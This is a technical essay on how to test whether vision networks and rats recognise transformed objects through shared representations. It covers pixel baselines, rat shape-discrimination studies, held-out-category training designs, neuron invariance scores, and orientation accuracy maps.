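The classifier has to be linear so that it adds little processing of its own. Its score on the transformed items matters more than its score on the training items, because a linear boundary can separate almost any small set of images if each image has thousands of numbers.

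If the pixel classifier does as well as the network under test, the network's success is weak evidence of a shared representation, although it does not show that the network relied on pixels. A low score for the pixel classifier rules out a linear readout of the measured features as the explanation for the network's success, but other shortcuts may still explain it.

### Whether rats use shape in shape discriminations

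Experiments on rats have repeatedly run into this problem. In the 1930s, Karl Lashley trained rats to jump at one of two cards. The correct card fell back to give access to food, while the wrong one stayed fixed and the rat fell into a net. Zoccolan (2015) recounts in *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* that the rats still chose correctly when Lashley changed the size of the shapes on the cards or broke up their surfaces. They failed when he reversed the brightness of figure and background, and they tolerated only limited rotation in the picture plane. When Lashley covered parts of the shapes, most rats turned out to be reacting to only one part, often the lower or inner edge. Dodwell (1957), in *Shape Recognition in Rats*, doubted that some of these experiments tested shape discrimination.

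Zoccolan traces the weakness to the paired cards. A rat choosing between a square and a triangle can compare the brightness of their lower halves. If the experimenter shrinks or dims both shapes together, the square still has the brighter lower half, so the rat still chooses correctly.

Minini and Jeffery tested for this shortcut in *Do rats use shape to solve "shape discriminations"?* (2006). Their rats learned to choose between a white square and a white triangle of equal area on a black touchscreen. The triangle stood on its point, so a quarter of its area lay in the lower half of its height, compared with half of the square's.

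Minini and Jeffery concluded that the rats had compared the lower part of the display and had not used shape. The rats still chose correctly when the experimenters turned both shapes by the same angle, up to 50–60°, which on its own would have looked like tolerance to rotation. But they fell to chance when only the square moved upwards, which reversed the difference in brightness low on the screen. They did worse than chance when the triangle stood on its base and the square was rotated into a diamond. Moving only the triangle upwards, which kept the original difference, had no effect. Neither did dimming the square, so the cue seems to have been the area of bright pixels and not their brightness.

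Zoccolan objects that a rat using only this cue should have reversed its choices when the square moved up, but performance only fell to chance. A clear reversal occurred only with the diamond and the upright triangle, where the bottom of the diamond resembled the point of the original triangle and the base of the triangle resembled the bottom edge of the original square. The rats therefore probably relied partly on the directions of the edges.

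In a second experiment, Minini and Jeffery varied the size and position of squares and rectangles so that only the ratio of height to width predicted the reward. The rats needed about 70 sessions to learn this task and reached only about 65% accuracy, so they could use a simple measure of shape when nothing else worked, but they used it poorly. The first experiment had never required them to use this measure, so their choices there show the strategy they preferred rather than the limit of their vision.

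### Forty new views of two objects

Zoccolan, Oertelt and colleagues (2009), in *A rodent model for the study of invariant visual object recognition*, designed a task to make such shortcuts harder. Six rats learned to tell apart two computer-drawn objects, each with three lobes. After a rat put its head through a hole and licked a sensor, one object appeared on a screen, and the rat licked the left or right tube to identify it. Only one object appeared at a time, so the rat had no second shape to compare it with.

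The rats first learned a single view of each object. They then practised with sizes from 15° to 40° of visual angle, and with rotations of up to 60° either way about the object's vertical axis. The experimenters varied either size or angle while holding the other fixed. Six sizes and nine angles make a grid of 54 views, in which the 14 trained views form a cross. The other 40 views of each object were new combinations of size and angle.

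Rats won't complete many trials without reward, so Zoccolan and colleagues rewarded correct answers on most of the new views and withheld all feedback on a block of the grid. The rats did equally well on rewarded and unrewarded views of similar size. They also scored above chance the first time they saw the new views and did not improve afterwards, which makes it unlikely that they learned the answers during the test.

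Five of the rats were then tested, without feedback, on two transformations they had never practised. The first was new lighting, which often reversed which parts of an object were bright. The rats scored about 75% and beat chance on 14 of 15 views, failing only on the darkest one, which also had the lowest contrast. The second was tilting the objects up or down by 10° or 20°, and the rats beat chance on all 15 views. These results are better evidence of transfer to a new transformation than the results on the 40 combinations, because those combined changes of size and angle that the rats had already practised separately.

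Zoccolan and colleagues also argued against pixel similarity as an explanation for success. On average, two views of one object differed almost twice as much, pixel by pixel, as the two objects did at the same size and angle. The difference between views of one object was also the larger one in a simulation of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision.

Vinken and Op de Beeck nevertheless found that a linear classifier trained on the pixels of the 14 views per object scored 93% on those views and 89% on the 40 new ones. They also trained classifiers on layer features from AlexNet and VGG-16, two networks that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A classifier trained on the first convolutional layer of either network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, was almost perfect on the new views. Classifiers trained on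 features from networks with random weights also scored high.

Both findings can be true because an average difference counts every pixel equally, whereas a classifier can ignore most of them. Suppose that in a nine-pixel image the top left pixel is black for object A and white for object B, and the other eight depend only on the view. Two views of A may differ in eight pixels, while A and B in the same view differ in one. If the classifier learns both objects in the same set of views, it gives all its weight to the top left pixel and labels every new view correctly. The comparison by Zoccolan and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the rats judged by overall resemblance, but not that they used a few reliable pixels.

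The same baseline gave a different result for natural videos. In an earlier experiment, rats had learned to swim towards a video of a rat and away from other videos, and then transferred this choice to new videos. When the alternative showed another moving object, the pixel classifier reached only 66% and classifiers on the first layers were at chance. In AlexNet, classifiers did not outscore the rats until the fourth convolutional layer. Classifiers on networks with random weights scored below the rats at every layer. Vinken and Op de Beeck concluded that this task required learned features of intermediate complexity, while the two-object task required no nonlinear processing.

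### Adding a rat's eyesight and head movements

Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025) replied in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* that this baseline had a much easier task than the rats. A rat has blurry vision and cannot resolve stripes finer than about one cycle per degree. Its head also moves in the viewing hole, so the same picture lands on the retina in a different place and at a different tilt on each trial.

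The researchers searched for the amounts of blur and visual noise that would make a simulated observer about as sensitive to striped patterns as a real rat. They then used measurements of head position to shift and rotate each image at random. They passed thousands of these altered images through VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. As before, they trained linear classifiers on each layer.

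With these changes, the early layers no longer solved the two-object task. Classifiers stayed near chance until the fourth layer. Their accuracy on the new views reached the rats' average, about 70%, between the sixth and eighth layers. When Muratore and colleagues removed the blur, noise and movement, the first layer again did better than the rats, as Vinken and Op de Beeck had found.

Muratore and colleagues added and removed blur, noise, shifts and tilts together, so the comparison does not show which of these changes matters most. Shifts alone probably do not explain the disagreement, because Vinken and Op de Beeck also varied the position of the objects and reported no qualitative difference.

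They also analysed an experiment with the same two objects that included sideways shifts and rotation in the picture plane. Middle layers again matched the rats best. In some trials, an opaque mask with randomly placed holes hid parts of the object. The rats' scores dropped only slightly, but classifiers on most layers did much worse, and only the final, fully connected layers came close to the rats. This comparison shows how difficult occlusion is, but it doesn't test transfer to a new transformation, because the rats had received feedback on masked objects and the researchers had to include masked images in the classifiers' training to get sensible answers.

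The outline test was closer to pure transfer. Rats first learned to pick out a three-lobed "tripod" from other objects. They then judged many randomly deformed tripods, some filled in and some reduced to outlines, without feedback. They accepted about 20% of each kind as the tripod. In VGG-16, the acceptance rates for filled and outlined tripods were far apart in the late convolutional layers and matched the rats' rates only at the end of the network.

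Muratore and colleagues also report that rats gave the same answer to the filled and outline versions of a deformed tripod about 70% of the time. Only the deepest layer of VGG-16 closely matched this rate. But similar agreement could arise by chance, since two unrelated sets of answers, each with 20% "tripod", would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the items. The image regions that influenced the answers provide better evidence. The researchers mapped these regions by subtracting the average of the rejected images from the average of the accepted ones. The maps for filled and outline tripods had a correlation of almost 0.4 in the rats, higher than in any layer of VGG-16.

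The masks provided similar evidence about different views of an object. The researchers located the features a rat relied on by recording which visible parts went with correct answers. For the tripod, these were mostly the tips of the lobes. The important regions in two views hardly overlapped on the screen, but they overlapped by about 30% after the researchers undid the transformation. The rats were therefore following parts of the object rather than a few fixed pixels on the screen. In the standard VGG-16, the overlap never exceeded 20%.

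Vinken and Op de Beeck showed that success on the original 40 views does not by itself require advanced processing. Muratore and colleagues showed that the shortcut largely disappears once the images resemble what a rat sees. Neither result identifies the computation in the rat's brain. Researchers testing artificial networks should calculate the baseline from the images that enter the network, after any cropping, shrinking or added noise.

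### Why the pattern of errors is a stricter test

Very different systems can have the same average score. Suppose a rat scores 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% on four views, for an average of 70%. A classifier that scores 50%, 60%, 80% and 90% on those views has the same average, but it does best on the views that are hardest for the rat, so the correlation between their scores is −1. A second classifier that scores 100%, 90%, 70% and 60% has a higher average, but it does best on the same views as the rat, and its scores have a correlation of 1 with the rat's.

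Rats also make errors that have nothing to do with recognition, because they sometimes try the other response even when the object is easy. If a rat would recognise a view with probability p but guesses between two answers on a fraction λ of trials, its observed accuracy is

a = (1 − λ)p + λ/2.

With λ = 0.4, a rat that recognises the object perfectly scores only 80%. A classifier that also scored 80% would match the rat's accuracy while recognising the object less well. But if λ is the same for every view, guessing only rescales and shifts the rat's scores, so it does not change their correlation with a classifier's scores.

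The two groups disagree less on this measure. Muratore and colleagues found that, with blur, noise and movement included, the correlation with the rats' scores on the 54 views peaked at about 0.8 between layers 7 and 10. Without those changes, it stayed low at every layer, even though the first layer was more accurate than the rats. Vinken and Op de Beeck had earlier used the activity in each layer to predict the rats' scores on the new views. The first convolutional layer explained about 35–50% of the variation, and higher convolutional layers explained more than 80%. Vinken and Op de Beeck fitted their predictions to the rats' scores on trained views, while Muratore and colleagues compared the classifiers' own errors with those of the rats, but both results point to processing beyond the first layer.

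Error patterns can also count against a complex explanation. In the experiment that introduced the deformed tripods, the researchers inferred that the rats that performed better used more advanced shape processing than the others. Vinken and Op de Beeck found that the first convolutional layer could account for about 85% of the variation in each group's scores across objects and sizes. The two groups may have given different weights to the same simple features.

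A matching pattern does not show that the features were learned or that a layer has a shared representation. In the study by Muratore and colleagues, a VGG-16 with random weights also reached a correlation of about 0.8 on the two-object task, but only in its deepest convolutional layers. Repeating filters across the image and pooling the responses from neighbouring positions was enough to produce this result, while an untrained network without this structure failed. The random VGG-16 also did poorly on masked and outline objects, so success on those images is better evidence of learned features.

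The comparison also needs reliable data. In *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023) tested 11 rats on 287 pairs of images and estimated the reliability of the rats' scores at 0.58. Noise in the rats' data could therefore partly explain a low correlation with a network. The rats' scores had a correlation of about 0.32 with all the network layers together, 0.39 with differences in brightness, and 0.34 with pixel similarity. Simple image properties thus accounted for part of the rats' pattern of errors, even in a task with many changes of size, position and angle.

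Schnell and colleagues also used the baseline to choose test items before the experiment. They selected some pairs on which a network's early layers did better than its late layers, and others on which the late layers did better. Rats scored 65% on the first kind and 56% on the second, while humans did better on the second. An experimenter can select items for a network similarly, by first training the baseline classifiers on pixels and early layers and then keeping the transformed items that they get wrong.

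## Keep some categories untransformed in training

A transformation that makes the baseline classifiers fail often makes the network fail too. Engineers usually fix this by adding transformed images to the training set, but success is then weak evidence of a shared representation, because the network was trained on labelled examples of both original and transformed images. An experimenter can get stronger evidence by transforming only some of the categories during training and testing the network on transformed images from the rest.

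### How the design works

Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, used the following procedure.

1. Divide the categories at random into two groups, the transformed categories and the held-out categories.
2. Train the network on both groups together. Whenever an image from a transformed category comes up, transform it with a probability of one half. Leave every image from a held-out category as it is.
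3. Test the network on new images, all of them transformed, and let it answer with any category from either group.
4. Score the two groups separately. Accuracy on the transformed categories measures within-category transfer, and accuracy on the held-out categories measures across-category transfer.
5. Train further networks with more transformed categories, adding new ones to those already chosen.

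Success on the held-out categories is stronger evidence because the network had no chance to learn those answers directly. Suppose it sees nails both ways up during training but sees corners only upright. It can develop a separate detector for upside-down nails, and the training labels will connect that detector to the answer "nail". No training image shows an upside-down corner, so nothing connects a detector for upside-down corners to the answer "corner". If the network labels upside-down corners correctly, something it learned from upright corners must also work on upside-down ones.

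That could be a shared representation, a conversion to a standard form that the network learned from nails and now applies to corners, or a feature that the two versions of the corner had in common from the start. The design makes separate detectors an unlikely explanation, but the similarity baseline is still needed.

Keeping every answer available makes scores comparable across networks with different numbers of transformed categories. All the networks choose from the same list, so a difference in scores cannot come from one network having fewer options.

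Jang and colleagues trained on both groups together because a failure to transfer would be hard to interpret if the network learned the transformed categories first and the held-out ones afterwards. If the later training changes the whole network, it may erase what the network learned about the transformation, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. If an experimenter instead freezes the earlier layers and trains only a new readout, those layers may represent the held-out categories poorly even without any transformation.

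### Twelve transformations in faces and photographs

Jang and colleagues trained a modified AlexNet on FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 photographs of 388 people, with each person as a category. They also trained ResNet-18, a deeper network, on ImageNet, which has about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested 12 transformations on the faces but only four on ImageNet (blur, high-pass filtering and two kinds of noise), because its photographs already show objects in many orientations, sizes, contrasts and colours. They made the blur and white noise strong enough that a network trained on normal faces recognised fewer than 10% of the transformed faces.

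When every category appeared in training both with and without a transformation, the networks learned to recognise images with that transformation but mostly failed on others. Transfer across categories generally improved as training included more transformed categories, at a rate that depended on the transformation.

| Family | Transformations | Across-category transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Greyscale, hue shifted by 180° | High after only a few transformed categories |
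| Convolutional | Blur, high-pass, horizontal and vertical filters, contrast inversion | Rose substantially |
| Noise | White noise, salt-and-pepper noise | Low for faces, similar to the convolutional family on ImageNet |
| Geometric | Thinning to half the width, rotation by 90° and by 180° | Lowest, with rotation well below thinning |

Networks trained only on normal faces already tolerated colour changes fairly well, perhaps because the photographs were taken in different lighting, so training on a few transformed categories could add little. Noise made faces hard to recognise even in the categories transformed in training, so the low score on the held-out categories is not evidence of a particular problem with transfer.

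The networks' failure with rotation is more informative. They could learn to recognise rotated faces of people they had seen rotated in training, but hardly any of this ability carried over to other people. Jang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that rotation is harder because it rearranges the parts of an object, so the network has to relate parts that are far apart, which feedforward networks do poorly.

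Transfer for the convolutional and noise transformations increased roughly in proportion to the number of transformed categories on FaceScrub, and much more slowly on ImageNet. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to faces all having the same layout, unlike ImageNet's objects. The two experiments also used different networks, but this is a less likely explanation because a third network, Inception, showed the same general pattern as AlexNet on FaceScrub.

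### When the transformation gives away the answer

When very few categories were transformed, within-category accuracy was close to 100%, higher than when every category was transformed. If only one person is blurred in training, blur alone identifies that person, so the network does not need to recognise the face. If ten people are blurred, a random guess among them has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, instead of 1 in 388.

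A confusion matrix, which counts how often images of each category receive each label, can reveal this shortcut. Suppose a network has 100 categories, ten of which were transformed in training. It correctly labels 20 of 100 transformed images from the held-out categories. The table compares two ways it could mislabel the other 80.

| Network | Correct | Wrong held-out category | One of the ten transformed categories |
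|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the transformation as a cue | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Makes errors at random | 20 | 72 | 8 |

Both networks score 20%, but only the network that uses the cue mostly chooses categories from the transformed group when it is wrong. In the FaceScrub experiments, Jang and colleagues found that transformed images from held-out categories were mainly confused with the categories transformed in training. The comparison with random errors matters because a larger transformed group receives more errors by chance. If the group contained 50 of the 100 categories, about half of random errors would fall in it.

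The cue can also hide a shared representation. Imagine a network trained to classify four shapes, A to D, that sees A and B upright and inverted but C and D only upright. Its hidden layer has one unit for each shape, which is active in either orientation, and a fifth unit that is active for any inverted shape. The usual training rule for classifiers lowers the scores of the wrong labels on every image. Each inverted A or B therefore lowers the weights from the fifth unit to the labels C and D, and no inverted C or D raises them. Suppose the fifth unit ends up adding 1 to the scores for A and B and subtracting 1 from those for C and D.

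| Inverted shape | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | A |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | B |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | A or B |
| D | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | A or B |

Within-category transfer is perfect and across-category transfer is zero, although the unit for C responds to C in both orientations. If the experimenter compares only the scores for C and D, the network gets both shapes right. The held-out items are therefore worth scoring twice, once with all the answers available and once with only the held-out categories. A network that fails the first test but passes the second has kept the information about shape, but its readout is biased against the right answer.

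The effect can be large. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained AlexNet on sharp and blurred photographs from 16 categories. When one category was never blurred in training, the network recognised 19% of its blurred images, compared with 78% for the other categories. When eight categories were never blurred, it recognised only 5% of their blurred images, compared with 87% for the other eight. Random guessing would score 6.25%, which suggests that the network had learned not to assign blurred images to those eight categories.

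Yoshihara and colleagues also measured the correlation between the network's internal activity for the sharp and blurred versions of each image. For the single held-out category, the correlation stayed almost as high as for the others, even though accuracy was low. Most of the errors were trucks labelled as cars. The network may have represented blurred trucks much like sharp trucks, but with a small difference that moved them across the boundary with cars. With eight held-out categories, the correlation fell clearly in the middle and later layers, so a biased readout is not the whole explanation in that case.

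Large networks pretrained on millions of images can also lose accuracy on transformed objects from categories kept untransformed in training. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, trained 11 such networks further on images of 54 kinds of object. When all the training images showed objects in a standard setting, moving the object lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points and changing the colour of the light lowered it by about 3. When the training images varied one of these properties in only half of the categories, the drop for the other half grew to about 46 points for position and 50 for lighting colour.

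The networks already handled both changes well, so a lack of invariance does not explain such large gaps well. A learned association between the change and half of the categories would explain them better, although Ibrahim and colleagues did not test for one. In their table, they describe the larger gaps as differences between the two halves, so higher accuracy on the varied categories may account for part of the increase. The gaps were noticeably smaller only for categories whose names were very similar in meaning to those of the varied categories.

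In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested the cue more directly. They trained ordinary classifiers and versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, on photographs, paintings, clip art and other kinds of picture. The networks then had to classify sketches from 15 categories they had never seen as sketches, choosing among 345 categories. A sketch is a new drawing rather than a transformed copy of a photograph, but the logic of the design is the same.

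| Sketches included in training | CLIP | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 27.4% |
| The other 330 possible answers | 28.1% | 22.2% |
| Only categories that were not possible answers | 36.9% | 30.1% |

Training on sketches of 330 categories did not help with sketches of the remaining 15, and it clearly hurt the classifiers. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned to expect every sketch to belong to one of the 330. Adding sketches of categories outside the list of answers raised the scores, which fits this suspicion because such sketches give practice with the style without favouring any wrong answer in the test. The added sketches came from a different collection, which might have helped for other reasons. But when Kempf and colleagues kept them in the training set and gradually removed the 330 competing categories, CLIP's accuracy mostly improved, as expected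 if the suspicion was right.

The drop for CLIP in the second row is only 2 points, and it disappeared when the researchers used a much larger set of training images that probably already contained many sketches. There is stronger evidence that removing the competing answers helps. CLIP trained directly on sketches of the 15 test categories scored 44.3%, which is higher than the best score without those sketches.

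The cue does not explain every failure. With very simple doodles in place of sketches, CLIP recognised 50.7% of the doodles from categories it had seen in that style and 1.7% of those from the 15 others. Kempf and colleagues first suspected captions that named the style, because these rewarded the network for keeping doodles apart from other pictures. Removing the style from the captions made activity in the last hidden layer for doodles more like that for other images, but accuracy on the 15 categories fell to 0.7%. In the earlier layers, doodles still shared fewer important units with other kinds of picture. Similar activity in the last hidden layer was therefore not enough for transfer.

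### A score for the invariance of each neuron

Accuracy on held-out categories is still indirect evidence, so Jang and colleagues also measured how much each unit's activity changed with the transformation. They call the units neurons. If f(x) is a neuron's activity for an image and f(T(x)) its activity for the transformed version, the neuron's invariance score for that image is

1 − |f(T(x)) − f(x)| / (f(T(x)) + f(x)).

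The score is 1 if the two activities are equal and 0 if the neuron responds to only one version. Activities of 0.8 and 0.6 give 1 − 0.2/1.4, or about 0.86. Activities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.8/1.0 = 0.2. Doubling both activities doesn't change the score, which is useful because a network can double a neuron's activity and halve its outgoing weights without changing its outputs.

The same property makes the score misleading when a neuron barely responds. Two activities of 0.001 give a perfect score of 1, but they show only that the feature the neuron detects is absent from both images. Most neurons are inactive for most images, so these scores could dominate an average.

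Jang and colleagues therefore set an activity threshold, τ. They first rescaled each neuron so that its highest activity for any test image, transformed or not, was 1. They then averaged its scores over only the images for which at least one of the two activities exceeded τ.

A neuron might have activities of 0.8 and 0.6 for the two versions of one image, 0.9 and 0.1 for another, and 0.001 and 0.001 for two more. Its average score over all four images is 0.76. With τ = 0.1, only the first two images count, and the average falls to 0.53. If the rule required both activities to exceed the threshold, it would also exclude the image with 0.9 and 0.1, and the average would rise to 0.86. That rule would remove the cases in which a neuron responds to one version and not the other.

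The threshold τ should be high enough to exclude meaningless scores but low enough to keep activity that the network uses. Jang and colleagues chose it by ablation. They tried thresholds in steps of 0.05, and for each one they set to zero all the neurons whose activity for the current image fell below it and measured the effect on accuracy. They kept the highest threshold that lowered accuracy by only about 1%, which was 0.1 for FaceScrub and 0.05 for ImageNet.

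They also silenced only the neurons above the threshold. These made up just 10–20% of the neurons for a typical image, but without them accuracy was very low, though still above chance. The score therefore covers most of the activity behind the network's answers. Goodfellow and colleagues' older measure, from 2009, used only the images that produced the top 1% of a neuron's activity. Jang and colleagues applied that cut-off and found that much of the network's accuracy depended on activity it left out.

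A high score still doesn't show that a neuron is useful for recognition, since a neuron that responds equally to every image also scores 1. Jang and colleagues reduce this concern by showing that most neurons were active for only 1–20% of the images. A low score can be misleading too. The outer two units of the column layer score only 0.5 for the nine-pixel corner, although the column network recognises the corner either way up.

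### Invariance grows with the number of transformed categories

In the layer just before the output, the invariance scores were low when few categories were transformed in training, and they rose as more were transformed. Networks trained with few transformed categories still classified those categories very accurately. This accuracy therefore did not require invariance, and the cue explains at least part of the accuracy.

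When many categories were transformed in training, the scores were nearly the same for transformed and held-out categories. A neuron that had become insensitive to blur in some faces was about equally insensitive to blur in faces that were never blurred in training. These similar scores are better evidence of a general mechanism than a high average score would be, because learning each category separately would have produced higher scores for the transformed categories.

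Across all the networks, higher invariance scores correlated with better across-category transfer for every transformation. Jang and colleagues conclude that invariance contributes to transfer. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because adding transformed categories could raise both, for example by weakening the cue. Their ablations do not establish it either, because the neurons were silenced based on their activity rather than their invariance.

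To find out what happens when invariance does not develop, Jang and colleagues removed the absolute value from the formula:

(f(T(x)) − f(x)) / (f(T(x)) + f(x)).

This specialisation score is +1 for a neuron that responds only to the transformed version and −1 for one that responds only to the original. A neuron whose activity is 0.9 for an upright face and 0.1 for the same face rotated scores −0.8. An average score near zero across faces is ambiguous, because a neuron that scores −0.8 for one face and +0.8 for another has the same average as one that responds equally to both versions of every face.

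In networks that had seen every person both upright and rotated, specialisation scores varied widely. Some neurons responded more to upright faces, others responded more to rotated ones, and many fell in between. The networks recognised both versions, so they seem to have relied partly on separate detectors whose signals were combined late in the network. This would also explain why rotation transferred so poorly, since a detector for one person's rotated face does little to help recognise somebody else.

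### Poor transfer from large categories to small ones

In real training sets, a category rarely lacks a transformation completely. More often, some categories have thousands of varied examples and others have only a few. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, studied this situation with Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 categories. They removed images until the largest category had 4,828 and the smallest had five. They rotated every image by a random angle in one version, changed the brightness of the background in a second, and made the strokes thicker or thinner in a third.

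They measured how much the network's output probabilities changed when they transformed a test image. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplies each original probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the new one and adds up the results. It is 0 if nothing changes. For the earlier example of a network whose probability of "nail" falls from 0.97 to 0.55, with "corner" as the only other option, the divergence is

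0.97 × ln(0.97/0.55) + 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.45) ≈ 0.47.

Like accuracy, this measure uses only the output, so it cannot show whether earlier layers treat the two versions alike.

For all three transformations, the probabilities changed more for smaller categories. Showing the small categories more often later in training weakened this pattern but did not remove it, probably because it repeats the same few images without adding new angles. Zhou and colleagues then gave every category five original images and made some categories larger only by adding more transformed copies of those five. The pattern remained, so the variety of transformations mattered even when the number of originals was the same.

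The transformation is a much weaker cue here than in the held-out design, because all the images in every category were transformed in the same random way. A rotated character is no more likely to belong to a large category than the category's size would suggest, so the cue alone doesn't explain poor transfer between categories. The transformation may still be a slight cue, because a category with five images covers only five angles, and at any other angle the network has seen only other characters.

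The large categories did contain enough information to help the small ones. Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to produce realistic variations of an image without telling it the category. It learned to vary the background and the thickness of the strokes, and it could do this for characters from the smallest category too. When they used its images as extra training data, accuracy averaged equally over the categories rose from 42% to 50% for backgrounds and from 39% to 49% for stroke thickness. The ordinary classifier had access to the same original images but did not apply what it learned about large categories to small ones. (Zhou and colleagues did not try this with rotation, because they knew of no network of this kind that had learned to rotate images.)

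### Matching new objects instead of naming them

Biscione and Bowers reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021). They trained seven standard networks on images of 3D computer models from ten categories, such as bottles, clocks and tables. Training applied one transformation to each network's images: a change of position, size, rotation in the picture plane, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. They then tested the networks on ten categories absent from training, such as cars, chairs and guitars.

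On each trial, the network processed a target image and five candidates, all randomly transformed. One candidate showed the same object as the target. Biscione and Bowers computed the cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), between the network's last-layer activity for the target (a) and for each candidate (b). This similarity is 1 when the two patterns are proportional. They counted the trial as correct if the matching candidate had the highest similarity, so guessing would score 20%. The networks scored about 90% for every transformation except viewpoint, where the score was about 70%.

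Networks trained on the same objects without transformations did worse. Training on one transformation did not improve performance on another, except that training on brightness helped with contrast and vice versa. Five objects from each of the ten categories were enough. On photographs of real objects, the score for viewpoint fell to about 60%.

This task is easier than naming a transformed object. The network chooses among five images, whereas AlexNet chose among 388 people. The correct candidate only needs to be more similar to the target than the other four are, so a similarity of 0.5 is enough if the others reach 0.4. If the candidates come evenly from the ten categories, none of the four wrong ones shares the target's category in about 66% (0.9⁴) of trials. In those trials, the network can succeed by telling a car from a chair, without distinguishing one car from another.

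The task also prevents the transformation from serving as a cue to the label. All the training categories appeared transformed, so training did not link a transformation with particular labels, and the comparison does not use labels for the new objects. This can change whether a network passes, as with the four-shape network from earlier. It labels an inverted C "A" or "B", but the cosine similarity between its hidden activity for inverted C and upright C is 1/√2, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 between inverted C and inverted A. With the same hidden layer, it would therefore pass the matching test but fail the naming test.

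The result depends on how strongly the network represents orientation. If the unit for inverted shapes were twice as active, the similarity between the two versions of C would fall to 0.45, and the similarity between inverted C and inverted A would rise to 0.8. The network would then match images by orientation and fail this test too.

High similarity between two versions of an object means little if the network gives all objects similar activity. Biscione and Bowers found that an untrained network did almost exactly that. They therefore adjusted the average similarity between versions of the same object, I, by the average similarity between different objects, U:

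adjusted invariance = (I − U) / (1 − U).

When I is 0.9, the result is 0.5 if U is 0.8 and about 0.89 if U is 0.1. Networks trained on a transformation scored high on this measure for new categories, while the other networks' scores dropped sharply after even small changes.

Biscione and Bowers's results show that training on a transformation can make a network's last-layer activity more similar across versions of an object, even for new kinds of object. They do not show that the network could name those new objects when transformed. It would first have to learn their labels, and Biscione and Bowers warn that this further training could erase the invariance. In their earlier work on changes of position, networks were more likely to keep the invariance when the new images were simpler than those used in the original training.

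## Map which transformations transfer

Biscione and Bowers's networks scored an average of about 70% across many random changes of viewpoint. A network that recognised every view fairly well could get that score, but so could one that recognised slightly turned objects perfectly and failed on most others. An experimenter has to measure accuracy separately for each value of the transformation to tell these networks apart.

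### What an average score hides

Suppose three networks learn upright shapes and then classify the same shapes at five angles.

| Angle | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 45° | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| 90° | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 135° | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 180° | 40% | 0% | 90% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Network A could have an imperfect invariant code, or separate detectors learned in earlier training. Network B's accuracy falls steadily as the angle increases, and similarity to the training images would be enough to explain this. Network C does best on upside-down images, so it may rely on a feature that a half turn leaves in place, like the black middle column of the nail.

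Averaging over different kinds of trial causes a similar problem. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed pairs of characters from 50 scripts to models that answer questions about images, and asked whether rotating the first image would give the second. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to almost everything. It correctly rejected 99.96% of the pairs that showed different characters but accepted only 2% of the matching pairs. Its overall accuracy was 51%, and guessing would score 50%, so accuracy alone would not distinguish this bias from guessing. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 77% by rejecting 99% of the different-character pairs and accepting 55% of the matching pairs.

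To map how accuracy varies with a single angle, the experimenter tests the same items at regular steps, plots the score at each step, and marks the angles that occurred in training. The plot also needs lines for chance and the similarity baseline. Separate plots for different items are useful too. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports that performance stayed almost constant on stoves as the viewpoint moved away from the reference views, but fell sharply on beds, coat racks and sinks.

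An object's orientation in space has three angles, so a full map is a cube. The experimenter divides the cube into small cells and colours each by accuracy. Averaging over one angle gives a flat map. Full maps need a lot of data. Twenty steps per angle make 8,000 cells, and with 25 test images in each cell, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

### Fifty objects, some of them seen from every side

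Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, made maps of this kind for networks trained to distinguish 50 individual objects, such as 50 models of aeroplane. They applied the held-out design to single objects. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in every orientation during training, and the rest appeared only in a narrow range. In one condition, two of the three orientation angles could vary by about 20° each and the third was unrestricted. The number of training images stayed the same regardless of how many objects appeared in every orientation, so extra images cannot explain an improvement.

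Cooper and colleagues tested three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, DenseNet and CORnet) and a vision transformer. The objects were aeroplanes, cars or Shepard-Metzler figures, which are chains of cubes with right-angled bends that psychologists have used to study how people imagine rotation. Random guessing among 50 objects would score 2%.

The networks recognised nearly every image in the orientations they had trained on. For the partly seen objects, recognition also extended to three kinds of new orientation: small rotations in any direction, rotations in the picture plane, and views with a similar silhouette. On one map for aeroplanes, the well-recognised orientations form a figure eight around two areas of poor recognition. Average accuracy outside the training range rose with the number of fully seen objects but stayed far below accuracy inside it.

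In the remaining orientations, accuracy was at or below chance. Below-chance accuracy suggests that orientation had become a cue to the label, since most orientations appeared in training only with fully seen objects.

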